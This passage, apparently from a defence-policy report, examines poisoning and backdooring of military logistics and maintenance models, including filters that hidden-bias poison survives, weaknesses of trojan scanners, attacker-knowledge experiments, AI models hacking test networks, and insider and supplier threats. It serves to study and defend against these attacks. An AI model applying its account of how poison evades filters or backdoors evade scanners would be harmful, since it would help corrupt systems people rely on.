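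The trigger could also be set off by accident, because ten thousand gallons is a round number that a headquarters might well order on a quiet day in peacetime. The ammunition cut would then come when it is useless to the attackers and easier to investigate. A rarer quantity would avoid such accidents, but somebody would have to order it at the right time, so the attackers would also need influence over a fuel clerk or an ordering system.

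Whoever manages ammunition in the Pacific is likely to notice first, since half a shipment is a large shortfall. Mohr expects a human operator to confirm what such systems propose, and that operator could stop the cut if the screen shows last month's quantity next to this month's. In peacetime, a stock count would probably reveal the gap before anyone needed the rounds. In a war, when every unit gets less than it asks for, a half shipment could look like ordinary scarcity, and a 10% cut almost certainly would.

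Mohr's other example, which concerns a live input, is less convincing. In it, an order looks to people like 10,000 gallons of fuel, but the system reads it as 10,000 short-range missiles. A picture has thousands of pixels in which to hide a small change, whereas an order typically consists of an item code and a quantity, and anyone who looks up an altered code can see that it is wrong. Suppliers would presumably also question an order for 10,000 missiles.

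Mohr is mostly concerned with the law, and argues that Congress should amend the main American anti-hacking statute to better cover attacks on machine learning. The CSET workshop had advised against such laws.

### Filtering records and tracing their origin

The most direct defence is to remove bad records before training. This works against crude poison, as the firewall's filter did, but researchers have found several ways to defeat it. Draganov and colleagues asked one language model to write short answers to everyday questions while secretly favouring, for example, the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the country. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the country.

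The poison remained effective against all 11 filters and similar defences that Draganov and colleagues tried on the data. One filter was a language model that was given an exact description of the attack and its target, and another defence paraphrased every answer. In most of these experiments, the entire training set came from the biased model, which is more control than most attackers would have. Numerical maintenance records also leave less room for hidden stylistic patterns than prose does, so the result is more concerning for text than for engine data.

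Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to create a backdoor by itself, but the same examples created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model apparently learned from the clean examples which feature was the trigger. This happened in both language models and an image classifier. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of records in isolation may therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless, whatever kind of records it contains.

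Provenance records can help when a filter fails. If the three false months in the parts example all came through one contractor's account, the owner can drop them, and the average of the remaining 33 months is 50 again. Draganov et al. and Hu et al. both recommend tracking where data come from, but neither group tested how much it helps. Its value depends on someone identifying the bad source and on the training set keeping the link to each source after cleaning and merging. A data team can easily lose that link.

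### Scanning the finished model

A buyer who never sees the training data can only examine the model. The American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme on this problem for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has clean ones for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful but takes much more computing.

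Some detectors that work perfectly on strong backdoors can do poorly on weaker ones. In one round with large language models, the four best detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. When the testers substituted models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. The test covered only 12 models, and in an earlier round on smaller question-answering models, most detectors' performance dropped very little. Still, an adversary who only needs a backdoor to work occasionally may have an advantage.

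A scanner can also raise an alarm on a model that nobody has attacked. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts such as a classifier that associates cows with grass. A maintenance model might similarly learn to expect early failure whenever a record carries the code of one desert base. The scanner would flag this model, but the alarm could still be useful because an adversary could exploit the shortcut.

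Changes in how the owner trains a model can also set off false alarms. One detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models. The owner of a frequently retrained maintenance model should expect such false alarms and recheck the detector whenever the training settings change.

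A newer scanner from Microsoft tries to make a language model output poisoned training examples it has memorised, then searches them for the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

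Its approach also relies on the trigger appearing when the model generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, for a backdoor tied to a topic (Harry Potter) rather than a fixed phrase, only one of 512 generated samples related to that topic. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a published trigger scanner on models that misbehaved on a type of task, and the poisoned models had a slightly lower median score than the clean ones (0.14 versus 0.17). Mohr's fuel order would be another kind of trigger, a number in a table. The TrojAI programme covered images, language, game-like control tasks and cybersecurity, but its final report does not list failure or demand forecasting among them.

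Defenders who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it completely. Reese and colleagues call this an unsolved problem because known methods weaken a backdoor without guaranteeing that it is gone. The owner of a small forecasting model can usually discard it and train another on checked records. Hershkovitz advises the people in charge of such systems to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working with doubtful outputs. In a parts office, that could mean keeping an older model, a frozen copy of its archive and a list of minimum stock levels set by hand. The older model is a safe fallback only if it predates the poisoning, and Hershkovitz warns that an adversary may plant a dormant manipulation long before the crisis it is meant for.

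## How much does knowledge of the model help, and are such attacks practical?

In many of the experiments on false and poisoned data, researchers assumed the attacker knew the model completely. A real enemy would usually know only part of it, would have to get access to its data, and might have easier ways to ground aircraft or delay supplies. How much this reduces the danger depends on what the attacker lacks and what they want the model to do.

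### A scale with four parts

The labels white-box and black-box describe the two ends of a scale, and researchers have not used even those consistently. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, point to two published studies of "black-box" attackers. In one, the attacker knew every measurement the model used, and in the other, the attacker had only the raw data. Suciu and colleagues propose describing an attacker by four separate things, whose initials spell FAIL:

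- Features: which of the measurements used by the model the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the type of model, its training and its internal numbers.
- Instances: how much of the training data the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

An attack can fail because the attacker does not know about one of the model's features. In an invented example, a model adds up points for a pump's temperature, its vibration and the metal particles in its oil, and raises an alert at 60. A worn pump scores 30, 25 and 20, or 75 in total. An attacker who wants to hide the wear does not know about the oil reading, so they practise on a stand-in model that uses only temperature and vibration and raises an alert at 45. The attacker falsifies the temperature reading to remove 11 points, which lowers the pump's score on the stand-in from 55 to 44, and expects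 the pump to pass. The real model still gives it 64 and raises the alert.

An attacker who knows the whole formula can still fail if they have little control over its inputs. Suppose they can falsify only the temperature, and any reading worth less than 20 points would look impossible for a running pump. The lowest total they can reach with a plausible reading is then 65.

Suciu and colleagues measured such effects on a model that reads handwritten digits with almost 99% accuracy. The attacker tried to make the model mistake one digit for another specific digit, and succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge. To simulate missing features, the researchers hid the edges of the pictures from the attacker, removing 32% or 62% of the pixels. The attack still seemed to work well on the attacker's stand-in model, but it rarely worked on the real one. In one test, an attacker with incomplete training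 data succeeded 19% of the time. Attackers who could change only 18% or 41% of the picture also did much worse, but those who could change 62% did as well as those who could change all of it.

The attacker's false confidence may help a defender more than the lower success rate does. An enemy who plans to hide failing parts in the first week of a war, but can't test the attack on the real model, may not discover that it doesn't work until that week. Extracting a copy of the model through queries would remove much of that uncertainty.

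According to Suciu and colleagues, companies that sell security software often keep some features secret and worry less about hiding the algorithm. A maintenance office could also keep some of its model's features secret. An enemy can probably get a list of the sensors, because many air forces fly the same types of aircraft, but would find it harder to guess how the model averages and combines the readings.

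FAIL describes an attacker's knowledge of the model, but someone attacking a logistics system also needs to know how people use the model's output, such as the failure probability at which crews replace a part. This may be easier to learn than the model's design, since the head of Marine Corps aviation told a reporter his rough threshold.

### RAND's experiment of 2022

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, measured how well one attack works as the attacker has less information. The researchers trained a small neural network to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers then altered every picture, computing each change in a single step, and varied what the attacker knew.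 An attacker without the real model had to compute the changes on a stand-in and hope they also worked on the original.

| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the internal numbers | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither training data nor design | 55 | 18% |

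Random guessing would get 10% right, so even the least informed attacker made the model nearly useless. That attacker did about 85% of the damage that full knowledge allowed. Knowing only the design added three points, knowing only the data added two, and knowing both added eight. These gaps are small, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary by case, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether a design or a dataset is the more important secret.

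Limited knowledge weakened the attack much more in the digit experiment, and the FAIL scheme helps explain the difference. RAND varied the attacker's knowledge of the algorithm and the training data, but left features and leverage at the maximum. Its attackers always knew that the model took raw pixels as input, and could change every one. The pictures were also so uniform that an attacker who gathered separate data could train a very similar model, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When they blurred the least informed attacker's training pictures to make them less similar, the real model's accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%.

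The attackers also had different aims. RAND counted any wrong answer as a success, while the attack on the digits had to produce a specific wrong answer. An enemy who wants to make a fleet's forecasts unreliable may therefore need to know very little about the model, but one who wants a particular tanker to look healthy probably needs to know a lot more.

RAND's percentages do not apply to logistics, because the experiment used a small image model and no logistics data. The attacker could change all 3,072 numbers in each picture (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Few attackers would have that much control over an aircraft's sensor data and repair records. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Defense Department run similar tests on the models it uses, which would be worth doing for maintenance models too.

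They also tested two ways to make stolen knowledge of a model less useful. The first was to train several models on separate parts of the data and keep some in reserve, so that the owner could swap models after a theft. This made each model easier to attack. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, the least informed attacker cut accuracy to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The second, scrambling the pixels in a secret way, worked much better against the attacks but reduced the model's own accuracy by 20%.

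### The case that these attacks are impractical

RAND concluded that computed attacks designed to hide objects were less of a risk to the Defense Department than academic papers implied. Its main evidence was a test in which researchers printed patterns designed to confuse three image-recognition models, attached them to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the models. Adding the patterns to images on a computer cut detection almost to zero, but the printed patterns worked only at low altitude, and above about 100 feet the camera could not resolve them clearly. Hiding something from an aircraft at a realistic distance might take a pattern the size of a football field.

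Zhang and colleagues add that video gives a defender many chances. If an attack fools the model on 99% of frames and a camera takes 30 frames a second, the model still identifies the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. That calculation treats each frame as independent, but successive frames look almost the same, so the real gaps could be longer. Maintenance models get far fewer chances. If a model makes one forecast after each flight, an attack with the same 99% success rate would leave it right about once in 100 flights.

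Crude methods sometimes did more damage than computed attacks. In a test on Mandarin recordings, software normally identified the speaker 82% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70% with a computed change, 56% with added static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. A 10% cut in the sampling rate was enough to seriously reduce accuracy, and a listener would not notice it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription software rather than to disguise the speaker. The test still shows that an attacker who knows nothing about a model can badly disrupt it.

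Defenders could also recover quickly once they had examples of an attack. Metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut one radar model's detection score from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%.

All these tests involved an enemy outside the network who had to fool a sensor. Zhang and colleagues left out attacks that alter the data digitally, because those require breaking into the network, and an intruder who has done that can also do more destructive things. They conceded that such an intruder could "subtly manipulate data" while staying hidden. They also left decoys and false alarms for later work, even though in their own scenario a flood of false detections occupies analysts until commanders stop using the system. In a maintenance unit, the equivalent would be a flood of needless repairs.

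### Conventional hacking

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, share RAND's doubts about computed attacks but are more worried about the systems. Both work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. They think conventional cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones, "assuming cyber access". An intruder who can edit a model's file does not need to compute a subtle change to its inputs.

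Several of Smith and Ingram's examples required no knowledge of any particular model. In early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The files exploited a weakness that lets a file run hidden code when opened, and files using the same weakness were still appearing a year later. In late 2022 attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Installation software downloaded the fake by default, which then sent user names and system files to the attackers. Smith and Ingram also cite academic work on models that misbehave only after their owner compresses them to run on smaller hardware. A maintenance model of this kind could pass tests on a server and then misbehave after being compressed and installed on an aircraft.

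Smith and Ingram argue that attackers' aims are also changing, from breaking into systems and stealing data to slowing a model down, flooding it with false positives or making people distrust it. The Hugging Face and PyTorch incidents are poor evidence for that change, because the attackers had the familiar aims of running malware and taking data. A defender can accept the argument about practicality without assuming that attackers' aims have already changed.

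### Quiet corruption and open destruction

RAND's objections apply less well to logistics, because an attacker often does not have to fool a camera. They can report a false stock level or enter 20 parts where mechanics used 50. The effect is also easy to predict, since an attacker can guess that lower reported demand will produce a lower forecast without the detailed calculations needed to find which pixels would make a model classify a dog as a ship. Detailed knowledge may matter more for avoiding detection, because an attacker who does not know how large a jump triggers a review may choose one that is too large.

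The argument that an intruder would rather destroy the system is harder to dismiss, because falsified forecasts may have to go unnoticed for some time before they do more harm than destroying it would. In an invented example, wiping a squadron's forecasting server disables it for a week and keeps two extra aircraft grounded each day, a loss of 14 aircraft-days. Falsifying the forecasts keeps only one extra aircraft grounded each day, but continues until somebody notices. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each day, the falsification lasts 20 days on average and the squadron loses 20 aircraft-days. At 10% a day, it lasts ten days on average and the squadron loses 10 aircraft-days, so the wipe does more harm.

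By this calculation, an attacker would choose covert corruption against units that do not check their forecasts and destruction against those that do. Timing could reverse the choice, because 14 aircraft-days lost in the first week of a war may matter more than 20 spread over a quiet month. An intruder could also falsify data for months and then wipe the server when war begins.

An intruder who can read a fleet's forecasts every morning might not falsify anything, because the forecasts are already valuable and any falsification risks exposing the break-in. This may be the best reason to expect more spying than sabotage in peacetime.

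### The falling cost of a break-in

RAND treated the need for a break-in as a serious obstacle, and Smith and Ingram assume access in their comparison. Recent tests suggest that break-ins are getting easier. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a British government test of whether language models can attack a simulated company network by themselves. The two OpenAI models in the title compromised the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

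Progress has been fast. As recently as April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The AI Security Institute has also said that attackers in its test networks start with initial access. The result is therefore more relevant to the ordinary business networks of contractors and shipping companies, which also hold logistics data and which Russian military intelligence has already targeted. It is not evidence that a model could break into a guarded military network from outside.

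An enemy would also need a capable model without safeguards. One source is open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. In the institute's 2025 tests, these models were six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking. The institute later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the best models' most recent jumps.

Criminals and other attackers are already using AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI-driven attacks increase since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Organisations that have already fixed known weaknesses should therefore be much harder targets. After the Zero Energy result, the agency told organisations to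 reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Easier break-ins also make relying on secrecy riskier. An intruder who reaches the server that holds a maintenance model may find the model file, feature list and training records together, and become a white-box attacker within hours. Keeping the design secret still helps against outsiders, but a defender with a limited budget should probably spend it on protecting the server first.

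### Doctrine, exercises and operations

Chinese military writing contains the most developed public doctrine for attacking an enemy's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises an article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, that names data, algorithms and computing power as targets. Attacks on data include feeding in junk or corrupted examples and changing how a vehicle appears to radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs to exploit a model's weak points. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise. PLA Daily argued that attacking all three at once works best, so the doctrine combines covert corruption with open destruction. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers also lists backdoors and data pollution as available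 techniques.

Chinese forces have practised both using decoys and detecting them. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, one side set out decoy guns and simulated the signatures of units and troops. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real targets, and that side revealed its positions by firing at them. It had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the exercise stopped. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment trained its pilots to tell real targets from fake ones.

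These exercises are good evidence that Chinese forces train for physical deception, which requires little or no knowledge of the enemy's model, but they are not evidence that China can poison a training set. The examples in Defense One concern finding and hitting targets rather than supply or maintenance, and none of them is an attack on a fielded enemy model.

Maj. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes similar operations in the Lieber Institute article *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). He argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of rivals' military AI. Such covert action would require a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti writes in a personal capacity, so the article is not evidence of American policy.

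Conti favours small distortions that build up over time, because they are harder to detect. He considers a compromised engineer on the other side the most effective way to deliver them, but also the riskiest. He expects poisoning to be useful even if the enemy suspects it, since officers who distrust their software may go back to slower human methods. He also warns that rivals could do the same to the United States, and gives a hypothetical example in which an attack causes a logistics tool to give critical supplies a low priority.

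Loss of trust would probably do less harm in maintenance than in targeting, as long as crews had kept their old inspection schedules.

In *The Data Is the Target*, an article on the legal and security site Lawfare, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They say military decision-support systems now guide logistics, among other tasks.

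Doctrine and proposals make it likely that capable states have considered attacking military models, including those used for logistics. Much less is publicly known about actual operations. Russian intelligence has targeted logistics companies for information, and North Vietnamese troops reportedly triggered false sensor reports on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, but neither case involved corrupting a machine-learning model. The absence of a known case is only weak reassurance, because a government that had poisoned a rival's forecasts would keep it secret, and the victim might mistake the effects for ordinary problems with spare parts.

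## How do insider and outside threats differ?

An outsider who wants to corrupt a readiness model must first break into a network or fool a sensor. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the data, the model or its outputs, and can do harm by misusing that access. Most insiders are honest, but honest people also enter false records, often because they are short of time, and a model learns from these just as it would from false records entered by an enemy.

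### Five actors

The table compares five actors who could make a forecast wrong. The entries are judgements, because nobody appears to have published measurements for military models.

| Actor | Access | Knowledge | Freedom to test | Chance of detection | Usual motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no access | Can watch roads and flights, or jam and forge signals | Public documents and guesswork | Only on a stand-in model | Almost none for watching, higher for forging signals | Military advantage |
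| Outsider using a stolen account or a contractor's network | Whatever the account or contractor can reach | Grows the longer the intruder stays | Some, but each test risks exposure | Moderate, because the activity appears under a real employee's name | Intelligence, or a foothold for later |
| Hostile insider | The permissions of their job | Local habits, and which checks people skip | Considerable | Low until someone looks, then high | Grievance, money, belief or coercion |
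| Honest person who shades or rushes reports | The permissions of their job | What superiors expect to see | Never tests on purpose, but learns which reports draw questions | Low, because colleagues do the same | Saving time, avoiding blame |
| Supplier that can change the model | The model itself, before delivery and at each update | Complete | Unlimited, on its own computers | Low for a well-hidden behaviour | Commercial, unless a government or a bribed employee interferes |

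The freedom to test an attack may be the most important difference between insiders and outsiders. In the handwriting experiment described earlier, attackers who could practise only on a stand-in model overestimated their chances of success. In a hypothetical case, a hostile supply clerk changes one month's demand from 50 parts to 47, watches the next forecast and waits to see whether anyone asks about the change. If someone does, it looks like a typing error. An intruder with a stolen password can try the same thing, but the account's real owner may notice an entry they didn't make.

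Insiders risk being identified because their names are in the customer's logs. When a supplier makes a change, those logs show little except that a new version arrived.

Foundjem and colleagues separate insiders from outsiders by whether a threat originates inside the system or remotely. This distinction is hard to apply when a foreign spy logs in with a mechanic's account, because the attack comes from abroad but the log shows an insider. An enemy can also bribe the mechanic or break into the company that employs them. When choosing defences, it is more useful to ask what each actor can change and whose name the log will show for that change.

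### Through a contractor's network

Much of the American military supply system belongs to private companies. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's September 2014 *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, private airlines provided more than 90% of the Defense Department's passenger capacity and over a third of its bulk cargo capacity. The head of Transportation Command estimated that over 90% of deployment and distribution transactions went through unclassified systems.

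The committee counted about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events aimed at the command's contractors between June 2012 and May 2013. At least 20 were successful intrusions by sophisticated attackers of the kind usually linked to governments, and investigators attributed all of those to China. The FBI or a defence agency knew of nearly all of these intrusions, but the command knew of only two, or one according to the inquiry's introduction.

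The command had required contractors to report certain intrusions since 2010. The rule covered more than 80 companies, but by August 2013 the command had received only two reports, both from companies that thought they did not have to report. None of the contractors that discussed the rule with the committee interpreted it as the command intended. One technology contractor had 24 intrusions in about five months and reported none to the command, because its contract included the rule only as an option, which the command had not taken up.

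The rule also covered only systems that held or carried Defense Department data at the time of the break-in, a gap that would matter in a war. Airlines pledge aircraft for emergencies, and more than 57% of the value pledged for long-range passenger flights in 2011 came from companies that did almost no flying for the programme that year. An intruder could break into such an airline's network in peacetime without triggering the rule, and still be there when the military needed the aircraft. After the inquiry, the command decided to require contractors to report any suspected breach, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014).

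In separate incidents from 2008 onwards, the Chinese military stole contractors' emails, passwords, source code and flight details, and compromised several systems aboard a commercial ship under contract to the command. The committee did not describe anyone falsifying a shipping record, but a stolen password often lets an intruder change records as well as read them. The committee cited the Defense Department's own view that stealing information takes much the same access and skills as attacking a network.

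### A supplier the customer does not trust

A supplier is also an outsider, but may have more control over a model than any service member. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. The dispute is over what a supplier might do, and neither of the two courts involved identified an actual case of sabotage.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain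 risk.

The government gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. It also argued that the company had become hostile during the negotiations and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Lawfare reports a related concern that Anthropic might have built undisclosed restrictions into its products.

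Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its public statements, and that it could not do what the memorandum warned about. It submitted evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts, and cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself. Updating it requires training a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

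Two courts have ruled, each on a different statute:

- On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on its distrust of the company. The court found unlawful retaliation for speech, a denial of due process and a breach of the procurement law that Hegseth had invoked.
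- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority, because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

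On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse expects the court to agree, based on three earlier cases in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive.

The evidence about access is more useful to a defender than either verdict. If a customer runs a fixed model on systems that the supplier cannot reach, the supplier cannot change it during a war. But the supplier could have trained in a backdoor before delivery, and standard tests may miss it, as they missed the date-triggered backdoors that Pallakonda and colleagues planted. Any supplier poses this risk, even a loyal one, because a single bribed employee could plant the backdoor. The risk recurs with each retrained version. A supplier that runs the forecasts on its own servers could change them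 at any time.

Suppliers can also disrupt a customer by accident. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government so the agency could use it. The court record contains no evidence of malice or negligence.

### An intern with a grievance

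The US Army lawyer who proposed poisoning rivals' data thought a compromised engineer would be the most effective way to do it. The clearest public case of an insider accused of sabotaging model training happened at a company and involved no foreign government.

Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The company later sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that Tian had tampered with the project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. No judgment in the case appears to be public, so these are still allegations.

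The amount of damage is also uncertain. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) put it at $10 million in its headline. ByteDance rejected online claims that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors, the chips that train such models, and cost millions of dollars. According to TechNode, the company said its online services and other commercial projects were unaffected.

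Tian was a capable researcher. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, reports that a paper Tian co-authored, published by ByteDance's technology department with Peking University, won an award at a leading AI conference that December. If the allegations are true, a trusted specialist damaged a model over an ordinary workplace complaint. Security vetting that looks mainly for debts and foreign contacts would probably not have predicted this. According to ByteDance's dates, the tampering continued into a second month, even though many people at the company understood the technology.

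### Honest people and false records

Much of the false data in a military archive probably comes from people who mean no harm. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, discussed the problem with scores of US Army officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. They cite a 2002 study in which company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012 the Army's inspector general checked 16 locations and found none where companies preparing for deployment could complete all their required training and paperwork.

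Wong and Gerras, who both taught at the Army War College, write that units can seldom admit to falling short, so they choose which tasks to do properly and which will "only be reported as done". If a company used all 256 available training days and reported 297, at least 41 of the reported days (14%) would be false.

That calculation concerns training, and conversations with officers cannot establish how often anyone falsifies a maintenance record. However, Wong and Gerras also mention someone writing off a shipping container of surplus Oakley eyewear in *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three*, a reprint of the study's final pages. Task & Purpose, a military news site, mentions motor pools' vehicle reports when discussing the study. Readiness models learn from supply and vehicle records like these.

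False records can bias a model in either direction. In a hypothetical example, crews must replace a filter every 300 flight hours. A rushed crew records the replacement but leaves the old filter in, and it clogs at 500 hours. The archive now shows a filter failing after only 200 hours, so the next version of the model recommends earlier replacements, which adds to the workload that led the crew to cut corners. If crews instead report a broken truck as working, the failure is missing from the archive and the model overestimates how long the part lasts.

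Routine misreporting also makes hostile edits harder to detect. Suppose staff enter 10,000 records a month and 2% are innocently false. An auditor who could identify every false record would expect 200, with a standard deviation of 14. A saboteur who adds 20 raises the count to 220, and a count that high would occur by chance in about one month in 12. If only 0.1% were innocently false, the auditor would expect ten, and 30 would be a clear warning. Honest errors also tend to cluster, for example before an inspection, which makes the count vary more and sabotage even harder to detect. A saboteur who is caught can also claim to have made the false entries in haste, as other staff do.

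Punishing false reporting more harshly could make people hide it better. Wong and Gerras recommend fewer requirements and leaders who will accept a report of 85% compliance in some areas. Their concern was professional ethics, but the advice also makes sense for security. Letting people record "not done" without a penalty would give the model accurate data and make the remaining false entries easier to spot.

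### Four real alarms among a hundred

A force could also install software that looks for suspicious behaviour by its own staff, but hostile insiders are rare. In a hypothetical force, 10,000 people can edit maintenance records and five of them are hostile. An alarm catches 80% of the hostile people and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is probably better than most alarms would do. It would flag four hostile people and about 100 others.

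| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hostile people | 4 | 1 |
| 9,995 others | about 100 | about 9,895 |

Only about one alarm in 26 concerns a hostile person. With so many false alarms, investigators may stop taking alarms seriously, and staff who repeatedly have to explain themselves may resent the system. For half of the alarms to be real, the software could wrongly flag no more than one honest person in 2,500.

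Misreporting by people who are not saboteurs makes this much worse if the alarm works by spotting false records. If 500 of the 9,995 others regularly misreport and the alarm flags 80% of them too, those 400 people bring the total to about 499 alarms for the office to investigate, with still only four saboteurs among them. The alarm correctly detects that the 400 entered something false, but it cannot show why they did.

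A second, different alarm would help. If it had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first one's, only about one honest person in the original example would trigger both, along with three of the five saboteurs. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, an honest mechanic who works nights and fixes unusual faults might trigger both alarms.

Giving fewer people dangerous permissions works better. All 10,000 may need to enter new records, but perhaps only 400 need to change old ones. Even if all five hostile people are among the 400, an alarm that monitors only changes to old records would produce four real warnings and about four false ones. Any of the five who are outside that group can no longer rewrite the archive.

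### Separated duties, second approvals and logs

Accountants and security teams have long used three controls that limit what one person can do. There is little published evidence on how well these controls protect military models, so the case for them here is based on reasoning and invented examples.

Separating duties means that nobody controls a whole process. One person might enter repair records, a second choose which records go into training, and a third release the finished model. A hostile mechanic could still enter false records, but couldn't remove the check that would catch them. The software's permissions must enforce this separation as well as the organisation chart, or an administrator with full rights can do all three jobs.

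Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second person confirms it. This protects well against a lone saboteur, but less well against an intruder who has stolen a contractor's whole password list and can approve the change from a second account. The approver should therefore confirm with something an intruder can't copy, such as a physical key. Software agents that act with staff permissions should not count as the second person.

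The approver also needs enough time to check each edit. Checking 200 edits a day at three minutes each would take ten hours, so an officer given that job will approve most of them unread. Wong and Gerras found that for many officers a signature had become a way of getting through the bureaucracy. Requiring a second signature on every record would add another requirement that people report as met without meeting it. An office could instead require approval only for changes to old records, bulk edits and new model versions. If that came to ten edits a day, the officer could check them in half an hour.

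A change log should record the old value, the new value, the time and the account, and it should be kept by someone who can't edit the records. It does not prevent changes, but it lets a data team undo all those made from a suspect account. It can also reveal honest shortcuts, such as forty inspections signed by one mechanic within ten minutes, which probably indicate haste. When an intruder uses a stolen account, the log lists the account's owner instead of the intruder, so investigators also need to know which device and location the change came from.

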